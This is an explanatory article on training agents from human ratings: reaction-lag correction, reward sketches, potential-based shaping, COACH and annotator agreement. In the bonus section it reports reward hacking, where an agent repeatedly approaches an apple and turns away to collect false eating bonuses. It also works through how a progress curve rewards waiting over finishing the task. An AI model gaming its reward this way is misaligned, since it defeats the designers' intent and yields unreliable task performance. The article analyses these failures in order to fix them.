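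*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to a neural network that learns from the screen images of an Atari bowling game. It assumed that every lag from 0.2 to 4 seconds between a behaviour and the key press rating it was equally likely. At about 20 steps a second, each press covers 76 steps, and each step gets about 1.3 per cent of the credit. People pressed a key roughly every 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds, so a typical step falls within the windows of three presses. If one press signals approval and the next disapproval, the network receives contradictory ratings for the same step.

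The two systems also use the credit differently. TAMER compares the press with the credit-weighted average of its predictions for the steps in the window. Suppose two steps share the credit for a press of +1 equally. Predictions of 0 and 2 would fit as well as predictions of 1 and 1, because both pairs average 1. Deep TAMER compares each step's prediction with the press separately and then weights the squared errors:

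loss for one step = credit × (predicted feedback − press)²

The error would then be zero only if both predictions were 1. Deep TAMER therefore pushes its predictions for every step in its long window towards the same rating, including steps the person never meant to judge.

The stacking video shows how much the choice of window matters. Suppose someone sees the block slip at frame 110 and presses the disapproval key one second later, at frame 120.

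| Assumed lag | Where it comes from | Frames that get the blame | Share of blame on frames before the slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 seconds | TAMER, Mountain Car | 114 to 117 | None |
| 0.2 to 4 seconds | Deep TAMER, bowling | 80 to 117 | 79 per cent |
| Exactly 1 second | GUIDE, maze tasks | 110 | None |
| Exactly 2 seconds | GUIDE, bowling | 100 | All |

The four-second window assigns most of the blame to frames in which the gripper is holding the block securely. Over many presses, some of these errors cancel out, because approval usually follows a good grip. The wide window also did little harm in the bowling game, where a ball takes time to roll. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, and six of the agents later outscored their trainers. But the wide window is a much bigger problem when a robot grips, lifts and drops a block within a few seconds.

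### Shifting the whole trace

A slider or a hovering mouse gives a value at every moment, so the simplest way to correct for lag is to shift the whole trace of ratings earlier. With a lag of d seconds, the rating for the frame at time t is the cursor's value at time t + d. GUIDE uses this correction. Zhang and colleagues argue that a constant delay is a reasonable assumption for continuous feedback, and that it avoids windows like Deep TAMER's, whose lengths have varied between studies.

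GUIDE's experiments used a delay of 2 seconds for bowling and 1 second for the two maze tasks, although the description of its interface mentions a single delay for all tasks. The researchers chose both delays by trying the system themselves. They did not measure the lags of the 50 participants, though they acknowledge that lag varies with the person and the task. Consistent with this variation, people with faster reflexes trained better agents in the hide-and-seek maze, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a closer match between feedback and actions.

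The delay also affects how fair the comparison with key presses was. For the bowling game, Zhang and colleagues kept Deep TAMER's window of 0.2 to 4 seconds, whose midpoint of 2.1 seconds is close to GUIDE's 2-second delay. For the mazes, they shortened the window to between 0.2 and 1 second, although they believed the typical lag was 1 second. If they were right, the steps people meant to judge were at the edge of the window, and any slower press missed them.

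Shifting the ratings to correct for a one-second lag leaves the last ten frames of a 20-second video without ratings, unless the software keeps recording the cursor for a second after the video stops. In the stacking video, these frames show the finished stack. The ratings from the first second are useless because they show where the cursor happened to be before the person had seen anything. An agent that learns while it runs has to wait for the lag to pass before it can use a rating.

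### Estimating the lag

An analyst can get a better estimate of the rating delay from the ratings themselves than by guessing. The usual approach is to compare the ratings with a signal that records when things happened on the screen, such as how far a robot's gripper is open. The analyst shifts the rating trace earlier in steps of 0.1 seconds and measures how closely it follows the signal at each shift, for instance by correlation. The shift with the closest match is the estimated lag, which can be calculated separately for each person and task.

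An even more direct way to estimate someone's reaction lag is to have them rate a few videos both live and by scrubbing through them to draw a curve. The scrubbed curve has almost no lag, so the shift that best aligns it with the live curve estimates that person's lag.

Many studies skip this step. Pacheco and colleagues allowed for a lag of 1 second, citing a 2013 paper on emotion ratings by Mariooryad and Busso, and Melhart and colleagues used the same figure for AGAIN. Both studies averaged ratings over three-second windows, so an error in the lag mattered less. If the true lag is 1.5 seconds, a sixth of the ratings in each window belong to the neighbouring one. With one rating per frame at ten frames a second, the same half-second error shifts every rating by five frames.

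Even a perfect estimate of the average lag leaves timing errors when lag varies from event to event. In the stacking video, for example, a rater might react slowly to the unexpected slip but quickly to the finished stack, which they can see coming.

| Event | Frame of the event | Frame where the rating changes | Lag in frames | Position after a 10-frame shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grip | 60 | 69 | 9 | 59, one frame early |
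| Slip | 110 | 123 | 13 | 113, three frames late |
| Second grip | 150 | 160 | 10 | 150, correct |
| Finished stack | 170 | 178 | 8 | 168, two frames early |

Although the average lag is exactly ten frames, the shifted trace still gives the slip three frames of undeserved credit and rewards the stack two frames before it is complete. These errors matter most at the moment of success, when a reward model must distinguish a block resting on another from one held just above it.

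Dynamic time warping can deal with uneven lags by stretching or compressing time so that similar points in two traces line up. One point in a trace can match several points in the other, so a slow reaction can move further than a fast one. In the example, aligning the trace with the gripper signal could move the reaction to the slip by 13 frames and the reaction to the second grip by 10.

This freedom can also introduce errors. If the rater lowers the line at frame 100 because the grip looks loose, a warp might match that dip to the slip at frame 110. The warning would be lost, and the rater would appear to have reacted to a slip that had not yet happened. Limiting each movement to a plausible range, such as 0.2 to 2 seconds earlier, rules out such matches. Melhart and colleagues used dynamic time warping more cautiously in AGAIN. They calculated how much warping each trace would need to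 match the others and discarded the traces that needed the most, without realigning any ratings. Pacheco and colleagues cleaned their data in the same way.

### When to rate live

Live rating is the only option when the agent has to learn from a person during the session, because there is no recording to scrub through. It can also work away from a screen. Pacheco and colleagues suggest turning BTrace into a two-button controller so that people can rate a physical robot while they interact with it.

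When people rate recordings live, the important events should last clearly longer than the variation in the rater's lag, because a correction can remove the average lag but not its variation. If a person's lag ranges from 0.8 to 1.3 seconds, the ratings will capture a five-second stretch of clumsy driving well, but the rating for a half-second grasp may still end up on the wrong frames. Live rating therefore suits qualities that change slowly, such as how smoothly a robot moves or how human an opponent seems.

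Live rating also suits tasks in which speed matters, because someone watching at normal speed can tell a firm hammer blow from a weak one, or a steady walk from a stumbling one. It works well for long recordings too, because a two-minute video needs no finer hand movements than a ten-second one.

Slowing the video down makes live ratings of short events more precise but takes longer. At half speed, a one-second lag covers five frames of the stacking video instead of ten, and rating takes two minutes per minute of footage, still less than the three allowed for sketching. But the rater loses the natural sense of speed, so this helps with grasping and stacking but not with walking. Scrubbing is still better when a reward depends on the exact frame at which a block slips or comes to rest. A team could also rate whole videos live, then scrub through only the few seconds around each sharp change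 in the trace.

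## What should the height of the curve mean?

A rating on the right frame can still train the wrong behaviour if nobody has decided what its height means. In DeepMind's two sketching projects, Rahtz and colleagues gave their contractors a height for each common situation in the apple game, while Cabi and colleagues gave the annotators of the robot videos a single instruction for all tasks.

### The drawing rules for the apple game

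Contractors drew on a scale from −10 to 10, using these rules of thumb:

| What the frame shows | Height to draw | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No apple, for example because the agent faces a wall | 0 | Nothing in view is worth approaching or avoiding |
| One or more apples, all far away | 2.5 | Turning until an apple comes into view is already an improvement |
| An apple close by, then closer still | 5, then 7.5 | Part of an approach should earn more than none |
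| An apple very close | 10 | The top of the scale marks the last moment before eating |
| Two apples | The height for the nearer one | Two distant apples should not count as much as one close apple |
| The edge or a red block too close, or the agent falling | −10 at once | Any distance that is not safe is unacceptable |
| A hazard and an apple, both close | −10 | Staying safe matters more than eating |

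Rahtz and colleagues told the contractors why hazards get special treatment, but the other reasons in the table are inferences from how the system uses the curves. Between the guide lines, contractors raised the curve gradually as the agent approached an apple and lowered it gradually as the agent moved away. Once an apple disappeared from the screen, the curve had to return to 0. Separate rules covered blurred frames.

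These heights describe only where the agent is. The instructions also told contractors that moving or turning towards apples is good, but an agent backing away from a nearby apple still gets 7.5 at first, while one setting off towards a distant apple gets 2.5. The reward model sees one frame at a time, so it could not have used a rule about movement, because a single frame does not show which way the agent is moving. For the same reason, when a simulator fault made an apple vanish as the agent approached and reappear when it backed away, contractors had to rate the apple as a new one.

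The contractors never drew anything between 0 and −10. They treated the agent as either safely far from the hazard or too close to it, so they didn't have to combine two distances into one height, for example when the agent was halfway to an apple and halfway to the edge. But this means the curve gives no warning. As an agent heads for an apple near the edge, the curve climbs and then drops to −10 within a frame or two.

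A sudden drop does little harm to an agent that looks ahead. The agent in the apple game can foresee the drop because it plans with the learned simulator. It imagines 128 sequences of 100 actions each, adds up the predicted rewards for each sequence, carries out the first 50 actions of the best one and then plans again. An agent that learned only from frames it had reached would get no warning of the edge until it was already in danger.

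### One instruction for every robot task

Cabi and colleagues asked annotators to draw progress towards the goal and use the green band for success. The same instruction works for lifting a cloth, stacking blocks or plugging in a USB key, so a new task needs no new list of heights. It also lets annotators use knowledge that nobody has written down. In stacking, for instance, the gripper has to hold the first block so that it can place the block safely on the second. An annotator can mark down a firm but badly placed grip, which a rule based on the distance between the blocks would miss.

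This freedom makes heights for unfinished work hard to compare between people. The robot instruction also differs from the apple rules by putting the highest point of the curve at success itself. In the apple game, the curve peaks the moment before success and falls when the agent succeeds.

### Why progress is not the same as reward

A progress curve measures how near success is. A learning algorithm uses the curve's heights as rewards and searches for the behaviour with the largest discounted sum. If the curve is high just before success and low afterwards, the agent can collect more reward by never succeeding.

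Suppose an agent is beside an apple, where the reward model predicts a height of 0.9 on the rescaled range from −1 to 1. The discount is 0.99 and the agent plans 100 steps ahead, as in the apple game. If it waits beside the apple throughout, it earns

0.9 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹) = 0.9 × 63.4 ≈ 57

If it waits for five steps and then eats the apple, the curve drops to 0 and it earns only

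0.9 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) = 0.9 × 4.9 ≈ 4.4

Waiting is worth about 13 times as much as eating. Going on to another apple after the first would add to the total for eating, but the agent would then earn the most by waiting beside that one. The agent has even less reason to eat the apple behind the gate, because doing so ends the episode and cuts off all further reward. Rahtz and colleagues noted that the optimal policy for their curves would be to walk up to an apple and stay there.

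The robot's curve largely avoids this problem because a finished stack stays in the green band and keeps earning the highest reward. But a progress curve can still discourage the last step if that step is risky. Suppose each frame scores 0.8 while the arm holds a block just above its target, 0.9 once the stack is finished, and 0.2 after a drop, from which the arm cannot recover. Compared with waiting, success gains 0.1 per frame and failure loses 0.6. An arm that drops the block more than one time in seven would collect more reward by holding it above the target until time runs out. A wider gap between the scores for success and near-success makes the attempt worthwhile at lower success rates.

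### A bonus for eating, and how the agent exploited it

To make eating worthwhile, Rahtz and colleagues hard-coded a bonus of 100, which the agent received when the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. They intended this pattern to indicate that an apple close to the agent had suddenly disappeared. In the example, eating after five steps now earns 4.4 + 100 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 99.5, compared with 57 for waiting.

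The bonus has to be about 100. Each step of waiting beside the apple adds 0.9 to the total but delays the bonus, which shrinks the bonus by 1 per cent. With a bonus of 100, a step of waiting gains 0.9 and loses 1, so eating at once is slightly better. With a bonus of 50, it would lose only 0.5. The best plan would then be to eat at the end of the 100 steps, and because the agent makes a new plan after 50, it could put off eating for ever. If the predicted height is exactly 1, a step of waiting gains as much as it loses even with a bonus of 100, unless eating sooner leaves time to reach another apple.

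The agent found another way to produce the pattern. It moved close to an apple, which took the predicted reward above the threshold, and then turned sharply away. With no apple in view, the height was 0, as the drawing rules required. The agent could then look back and repeat this. If one turn away and back took 20 steps, for example, five false bonuses would fit into a plan and be worth about 315 after discounting, while eating all three apples could bring at most 300 in bonuses.

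The agent's planning method made this trick easy to find. Each action sequence it imagined began with a random number of turns in one direction, followed by walking straight ahead, so many sequences started by turning away. Because none included standing still, the waiting example shows what the summed curve favours, not exactly what this agent would have done without the bonus.

When robots in the DeepMind experiments earned high rewards for undesired behaviour, Cabi and colleagues had annotators sketch those episodes and then retrained the reward model. Better sketches could not have removed the false bonuses in the apple game, because the high value beside the apple and the 0 after the turn were both correct. The mistake was in the rule that treated a high value followed by a 0 as proof of eating.

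The rule also missed real meals. A contractor's 7.5 becomes 0.75 after rescaling, only 0.05 above the threshold, so a slightly low prediction was enough to lose the bonus. Rahtz and colleagues found that their agent was quite sensitive to such errors. A second apple in view could also make the agent miss the bonus. Under the drawing rules, the height after eating the first apple would then be at least 2.5, or 0.25 after rescaling, which is too high to trigger the bonus unless the second apple also leaves the view within 15 steps. Two apples could plausibly be in view together, since the two in the open always start in the same area.

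Finally, the bonus can make reaching an apple outweigh avoiding a hazard. The drawing rules put safety first within each frame, but a frame at −10 lowers the agent's reward by only 1 after rescaling. Ten frames beside a red block lower it by at most 10, while an apple adds up to 100. In the arena with the red blocks, the blocks are on the way to the apples, so an agent may well face this choice. If safety has to come first over a whole episode, the penalty must outweigh the bonus, or a separate constraint must rule out unsafe plans.

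### Rewarding the change in height

Researchers had met similar problems long before reward sketching. In 1998, an agent that received a reward for making progress towards a goal on a simulated bicycle learned to ride in loops and collect the reward again and again. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add guiding rewards without creating such loops. Their method, potential-based reward shaping, assigns a number called a potential to every situation and rewards the agent for changes in it. With the height of a sketch as the potential, the extra reward for one step is

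γ × (height at the next frame) − (height at this frame)

For an agent waiting at 0.9, this gives 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009 per step. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 gains 0.094. Turning away from the apple loses 0.9 and turning back gains 0.891, so the agent loses reward each time it repeats the cycle.

The method works because the intermediate heights cancel. Writing h₀ for the height at the start and h₁, h₂ and so on for the later heights, the discounted sum over T steps is

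(γh₁ − h₀) + γ(γh₂ − h₁) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γh_T − h_{T−1}) = γᵀh_T − h₀

Each height between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out of the total. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as adding the potential at one step and removing it at the next. If the last height counts as 0, the total is −h₀ whatever the agent does, so the extra rewards cannot change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward could make a worse policy the best one unless we know more about the environment.

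*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sets out the conditions for this guarantee. In tasks that end, setting the potential to 0 at every final state is enough. A plan with a fixed length needs a similar adjustment at its last step. The waiting example shows why the potential at the end matters.

| What the agent receives | Total for waiting 100 steps | Total for eating after 5 steps |
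|---|---|---|
| Height at each step | 57 | 4.4 |
| Height at each step, and 100 for eating | 57 | 99.5 |
| Change in height | −0.57 | −0.90 |
| Change in height, with the last height set to 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| The same, and 1 for eating | −0.90 | 0.05 |

Without the adjustment, waiting still looks slightly better, because the agent ends the plan at a height of 0.9, which has not yet been subtracted from its total. With the adjustment, the two plans tie with each other and with every other plan, including one in which the agent stares at a wall for 100 steps. Changes in height can help an agent find success sooner, but they give it no reason to prefer success, so success needs its own reward. Bahrpeyma therefore applies the guarantee only where the task's original reward remains in the sum, not where a learned reward replaces it.

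If the agent is also rewarded for changes in height, the success reward can be small. In the example, 1 for eating is enough, but a team still needs a reliable way to detect success. The green band in the robot sketches already provides one, so a team could reward each frame in the band and use the rest of the curve as the potential. Detecting an eaten apple takes more than one frame, because the apple has to be visible in one frame and gone in a later one. For a comparison with sparse labels, Rahtz and colleagues gave their reward model five frames at a time for this reason.

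Another advantage is that mistakes in the curve no longer change the goal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the best policy stays the same even if the potential is wrong or changes during training. A team could therefore keep correcting its sketches while the agent learns. But a poor potential can make learning much slower. A height that rises from 0.25 to 0.9 over 50 frames gains only 0.013 per frame. If a reward model's predictions vary by 0.05 from one frame to the next, that noise would hide the gain, even though the variations cancel in the total.

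The method also cancels penalties for hazards. An agent that enters the danger zone drops to a height of −1 and loses reward, but gets it back when it leaves. While it stays there, it earns 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 per step. If it falls and the episode ends, setting the final height to 0 gives it +1. A team that uses this method must therefore put the penalty for falling into the task's own reward, alongside the reward for success.

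### Reward, action value or advantage?

The drawing rules for the apple game define what each height means. People who rate an agent live usually have no such rules, and may be commenting on its latest action instead of its situation. Researchers have interpreted these ratings in three main ways.

| Interpretation | System | Meaning of a high rating | How the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | GUIDE | This moment is worth a lot | Seeks the largest sum over time |
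| Value of an action | TAMER | This action is good, taking its consequences into account | Picks the action with the highest predicted rating |
| Advantage | COACH | This action is better than what the agent usually does | Becomes more likely to repeat the action |

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, introduced COACH after finding that people judge an action partly by what the agent did before. They define the advantage of action a in situation s as

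A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then behaves as usual, and V is the return it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose a robot arm with a loose grip can expect a return of 50 if it tightens its fingers and 30 if it lifts straight away. If it usually lifts and tightens its fingers only 20 per cent of the time, V is 34 and the advantage of tightening is 16. Once it tightens them 90 per cent of the time, V is 48 and the advantage is only 2. The action is as good as before, but a rater who reports advantages will have almost stopped praising it.

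To test this idea, MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, people rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from an electric shock to praise and treats. The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two episodes, the dog walked straight through the green squares for some people, took an unnecessary detour around them for others, and took the best route for the rest. In the third episode, every dog took the detour.

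| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating of the first step of the detour | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step earned praise from people who had seen the dog do worse and criticism from the others. If ratings measured a fixed reward or a fixed action value, the three groups should have agreed. Advantage explains the change of sign but does not fit all the numbers. For a dog that had already taken the detour twice, a third detour was normal, so its advantage should have been about 0, but its mean rating was −18.3. The dog that had got worse should have received the lowest rating, but its mean was higher than the unchanged dog's, although the difference was not statistically significant. People may have expected the dog to improve with training and marked it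 down when it did not. The researchers had also told them in advance how good their dog was, which probably made any change more noticeable.

COACH uses each rating to adjust the policy directly:

change in the policy's parameters = learning rate × rating × ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of the action, and the last term is the direction in which the parameters must move to make it more likely. A positive rating makes the action more common, a negative one makes it rarer and a rating of 0 changes nothing. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of the method converges if the ratings equal the advantage. In practice, people can only estimate what the agent usually does by watching it.

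MacGlashan and colleagues also compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned all five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones, but tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, the robot had to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. The trainer gave many rapid rewards for staying still, which added up to a high value. When the robot later stayed still with both objects in view, the trainer rewarded it once, and the robot drove off. TAMER had treated the single reward as a new, lower estimate of the value of staying. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. The test shows that TAMER can fail in this way, but the researchers designed it to expose the weakness and one of them did all the training, so it doesn't show how often such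 failures would occur.

When the curve shows closeness to an apple, neither alternative removes the waiting problem. An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted rating would not eat the apple, because the curve drops to 0 in the frame after it eats. An agent that treats the height as an advantage would learn to repeat whatever it was doing when the curve was at 0.9, including waiting. Both interpretations suit ratings of the agent's behaviour, but a progress curve measures its situation.

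Mixing the two causes problems for a reward model. In Ji and Chen's example, an agent is searching for an object, and people may reward exploration early in training but penalise it later, once they expect the agent to head for its goal. A model that must give similar frames the same reward cannot match both ratings. Written rules based on distance remove this problem by fixing the standard in advance. An instruction to draw progress lets the standard shift more, since someone who has just watched a hundred clumsy attempts may rate the first decent grip generously.

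### Tasks in several stages

Contractors drew a separate rise for each apple, so the curve drops between stages, and the rest of the system has to handle that drop. A single curve for the whole task relies on the annotator's memory. Rahtz and colleagues concluded that dense rewards are hard to use for multi-stage tasks.

How serious this is depends on whether a completed stage leaves a visible trace. In block stacking, one frame shows whether the gripper holds the green block and whether the block is on the red one, so a single curve works well and neither the annotator nor the reward model needs memory of earlier frames. An eaten apple leaves no trace, so the correct height for a frame showing only a bare wall could be 0, ⅓ or ⅔, depending on how many of the three apples the agent has eaten. A reward model given only that frame would have to predict some average of these heights.

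Software could keep the count instead. If each apple counts as a third of the task, total progress is (k + p)/3, where k is the number of apples eaten and p is the height for the next one. Progress is 0.30 when the agent is beside the first apple, at p = 0.9, and 0.33 after the agent eats it, even if no other apple is in view. Over 100 steps, the agent now earns 19 by waiting and 21 by eating after five steps, without any bonus. The last apple remains a problem because eating it ends the episode, while an agent waiting beside it collects 0.97 per step for as long as the episode lasts. Eating the last apple therefore still needs its own reward.

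A count of completed stages can also be part of the potential in potential-based shaping. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on everything the agent has visited so far. However, the software can count apples correctly only if it can tell when the agent has eaten one, which the original bonus rule failed to do.

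The list of stages also has to be complete. The drawing rules gave no height for approaching or stepping on the button that opens the gate to the third apple. An agent doing either with no apple in view scored 0, the same as one facing a wall. In the arena with the open edge, the trained agent ate two of the three apples on average. The missing height may partly explain why it did not eat more, though Rahtz and colleagues also found errors in the simulator and the reward model that could have kept it from the third apple.

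## How consistent are annotators, and can they be calibrated?

Even with a written rule, such as drawing 10 when an apple is very close, each annotator has to decide what counts as very close. Two people may therefore use different scales, which one fixed conversion per person can correct. One person's standard may also drift, so that the same grip gets a lower rating in the fourth hour than in the first, and correcting this needs a conversion that changes over time. No conversion can help if an annotator misses the slip in the stacking video because they are not paying attention or cannot judge what they see.

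### Same shape, different heights

The main evidence that annotators score on different scales comes from DeepMind's robot project. Cabi and colleagues found that annotators often did this, even though they agreed well on which moments of an episode were better than others. The team therefore trained its reward model on the ranking of moments within an episode. They give no agreement figure, so it is unclear how closely annotators agreed on the ranking or how much their scales differed.

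The apple game provides little evidence about annotator consistency. Rahtz and colleagues list one contractor for each round of feedback, so agreement between annotators can't be measured within a round. Any difference in the curves between rounds could have come from the contractor or the videos.

To see what an agreement figure would measure, suppose two annotators rate five moments of the stacking video:

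| Annotator | Before the grip | First grip | After the slip | Second grip | Finished stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The curves have the same shape, but B's is 0.2 lower throughout. Three common measures treat this difference differently.

Pearson's correlation shows how closely two curves rise and fall together, whatever their average height or spread:

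correlation = s_AB / (s_A × s_B)

Here s_AB is the covariance, the average product of the two curves' differences from their own means, and s_A and s_B are the curves' standard deviations. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

The concordance correlation also penalises differences in height and spread. With m_A and m_B as the means,

concordance = 2 × s_AB / (s_A² + s_B² + (m_A − m_B)²)

It reaches 1 only if the curves are identical.

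Agreement on direction is the share of steps at which both curves rise, both fall or both stay level. Booth and Narayanan (2020), in *Fifty shades of green*, proposed a version called signed differential agreement (SDA). It can be calculated as the share of steps at which the directions match minus the share at which they differ, so it also runs from −1 to 1.

In the example, each curve has a variance of 0.048. The covariance is also 0.048, because B's curve is a shifted copy of A's. This gives

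correlation = 0.048 / 0.048 = 1

concordance = 2 × 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.048 + 0.2²) = 0.096 / 0.136 ≈ 0.71

Both curves go up, down, up and up. They agree on direction at all four steps, so the SDA is 1. Comparing A's curve with two other altered copies shows what else each measure can detect.

| Curve compared with A's | Correlation | Concordance | Same direction | SDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 lower throughout (B) | 1 | 0.71 | 100 per cent | 1 |
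| Half the height throughout | 1 | 0.32 | 100 per cent | 1 |
| One step late, starting at 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 25 per cent | −0.5 |

Two annotators' curves can therefore correlate perfectly even when the annotators seriously disagree. Under the 0.85 threshold that Cabi and colleagues used, A's curve counts as a success and B's does not. Correlation and direction are enough if a team uses only the order of moments, but a team that uses the heights as rewards also needs the concordance. In live ratings, a difference in lag lowers all three measures, so the analyst should align the curves before blaming the annotators' judgement.

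Measuring agreement by whether annotators' ratings move in the same direction counts a hand tremor as much as a drop from 0.7 to 0.4. Analysts can reduce this problem by treating changes below a threshold, such as 0.05, as no change.

### Can a simple conversion fix the scale?

A conversion works best if each person's scale is a distorted copy of the same underlying judgement. Booth and Narayanan tested this idea with a target signal they knew in advance, and their results suggest that monotonic functions can describe annotators' distortions. Such a function may stretch or squash parts of the scale, but it never reverses the order of two values. For example, an annotator who squares every value would draw 0.5 as 0.25 and 0.9 as 0.81, so the better moment still gets the higher rating.

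If the same holds for reward curves, a few anchor images (frames with an agreed height) can reveal a person's scale. Suppose the team has agreed on 0.3 for an open gripper near the block and 0.9 for a finished stack. B draws these at 0.1 and 0.7, so adding 0.2 converts B's curve to the agreed scale and moves the firm grip from 0.5 to 0.7. If another annotator draws everything at half height, the anchors will be at 0.15 and 0.45, and doubling the curve corrects it. Two anchors are enough to correct a shift and a uniform stretch, but a nonlinear scale needs more, especially in the middle.

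People agree more easily on how to rank brightness levels than on how to rank robot behaviours. One annotator may prefer a slow, firm grip to a quick, loose one, while another prefers the reverse. No monotonic conversion of their scores can reconcile them, because they disagree about the task and not just the scale.

### Do standards drift?

Most evidence that a person's standard changes comes from people who rate an agent while it learns. Ji and Chen analysed ratings from the 50 people in the GUIDE study, who rated game agents by hovering a mouse. Each rating applied to a clip of three images. Ji and Chen passed the clips through DINO, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers describing its content. They then plotted the lists in two dimensions using t-SNE, which tries to keep similar items close together, and coloured each point by its rating.

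If people had rated similar behaviour consistently, neighbouring points should have had similar colours. For most of the 50 participants, Ji and Chen saw no clear pattern in any of the three games. They also picked eight of one participant's clips from each game and paired each with its nearest neighbour on the map that was at least 100 steps earlier or later. The paired clips looked nearly identical but had very different ratings.

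The maps are good evidence of inconsistency but weak evidence of drift. The colours show the rating but not when the person gave it, so drift and random error would look the same. Ji and Chen do not report how ratings changed over time. They also do not compare the distant pairs with similar clips rated close together, which would show how much of the difference was ordinary noise. Errors in the correction for reaction lag add to that noise.

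The two-dimensional projection cannot preserve all the distances between long lists of numbers, so some neighbours on the map may be less similar than they appear. DINO may also miss a small detail that matters a lot to a person, such as whether the agent is turning towards the treasure or away from it. Looking at the paired clips catches some of these errors, but Ji and Chen show such pairs for only one person.

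A second result fits drift better. Ji and Chen's reward models trained better agents when they were built by comparing only ratings given within the same five seconds, rather than ratings from the whole session. Slowly changing standards would explain this, because a person's standard would hardly move in five seconds. But comparing nearby moments also removes other differences, such as those between one episode and the next.

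The virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues is stronger evidence that standards depend on what people have just seen, because it kept the rated behaviour the same and varied only what came before. A direct test of drift in reward curves would show the same person the same clip at different times. If an annotator draws the curve at 0.60 for a firm grip in the first hour and at 0.45 in the fourth, and scores for other repeated clips fall by similar amounts, the standard has drifted. Repeats a few minutes apart would show how much the person's scores ordinarily vary. Teams that rate recordings can easily repeat clips, but in live training the agent never does exactly the same thing twice, so the team would have to slip in replays.

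### Do some people give better ratings?

Before the 50 people in the GUIDE study rated any agents, Zhang and colleagues gave them six short cognitive tests:

| Test | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eye alignment | Line up a ball with a target across the screen within 5 seconds | Distance from the target |
| Reflex | Click when the screen turns from yellow to green | Reaction time |
| Theory of behaviour | Watch a ball move in a fixed pattern, then predict where it will be | Distance from the true position |
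| Mental rotation | Find the one piece of three that cannot be rotated to match a target | Share correct |
| Mental fitting | Find the one piece of three that fits a target | Share correct |
| Spatial mapping | Watch an agent in a maze with a restricted view, then pick that maze out of three | Share correct |

People who scored higher on the cognitive tests tended to train better agents, and the 15 top scorers did better than the full group of 50. Mental rotation and mental fitting scores best predicted overall success. This is plausible for the two maze games, where a rater has to picture the layout to tell useful exploration from wandering.

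The strength of the relationship between test ranking and agent performance is unclear. The preprint reports a correlation of 7.522, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1, and a p-value of 0.001. With 50 people, a correlation of about 0.45 would produce this p-value, and the test ranking would then account for about a fifth of the variation in agent performance. If the decimal point were misplaced and the correlation were 0.7522, the p-value would be far smaller. Zhang and colleagues show the correlations for individual tests only in charts.

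The six tests were also short, with only six trials each. In the three tests where people chose between three options, about one person in ten would get at least four trials right by guessing. Such noise usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is. But six tests and three games produce 18 correlations, so one or two could look significant by chance.

Agent performance is an indirect measure of rating quality, because two training runs with equally good ratings can produce different agents. People with good test scores may simply have been more attentive or more used to video games. The results support trying such tests when recruiting raters for maze games, but not rejecting people for other rating jobs because of a poor mental rotation score.

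Rating quality also affected which training method worked best. Ji and Chen's method, which compares nearby ratings, beat GUIDE in all three games when it used ratings from the 15 top scorers. With ratings from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game until they combined different people's reward models by voting.

Inattention is easier to detect. In the AGAIN study of game players, Melhart and colleagues removed 121 of 1,116 rated sessions. They dropped 24 because of a wrong length or fewer than ten entries, 28 because the rating curves were almost flat, and 69 because the curves differed too much from everyone else's. The last two rules can also remove accurate ratings, since a flat curve is correct if the robot never moves, and an unusual curve may come from the only annotator who noticed a fault. Comparing curves for the same video is safer, but Melhart and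 colleagues could not do this because each person rated their own games.

### Does an active annotator do a better job?

An annotator who moves the wheel often might be paying close attention or just fidgeting. *The Ordinal Annotation Game* (Pinitas, 2026) examines which is more likely. In one experiment, 20 people traced changes in a colour's intensity and a tone's pitch. In another, five researchers rated how engaging clips of shooting games were. Pinitas rescaled each trace from 0 to 1, cut it into overlapping three-second windows, and labelled each window −1, 0 or +1 for falling, level or rising. An annotator's activity is the average change in label from one window to the next, and their agreement is the share of windows in which they chose the most common label.

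Each 0.1 increase in annotator activity was associated with about 6 percentage points more agreement on colour and a similar increase on pitch, but about 10 points less agreement on engagement. Pinitas concludes that active annotators follow a shared signal when the quality they are annotating is concrete, but private criteria when it is abstract.

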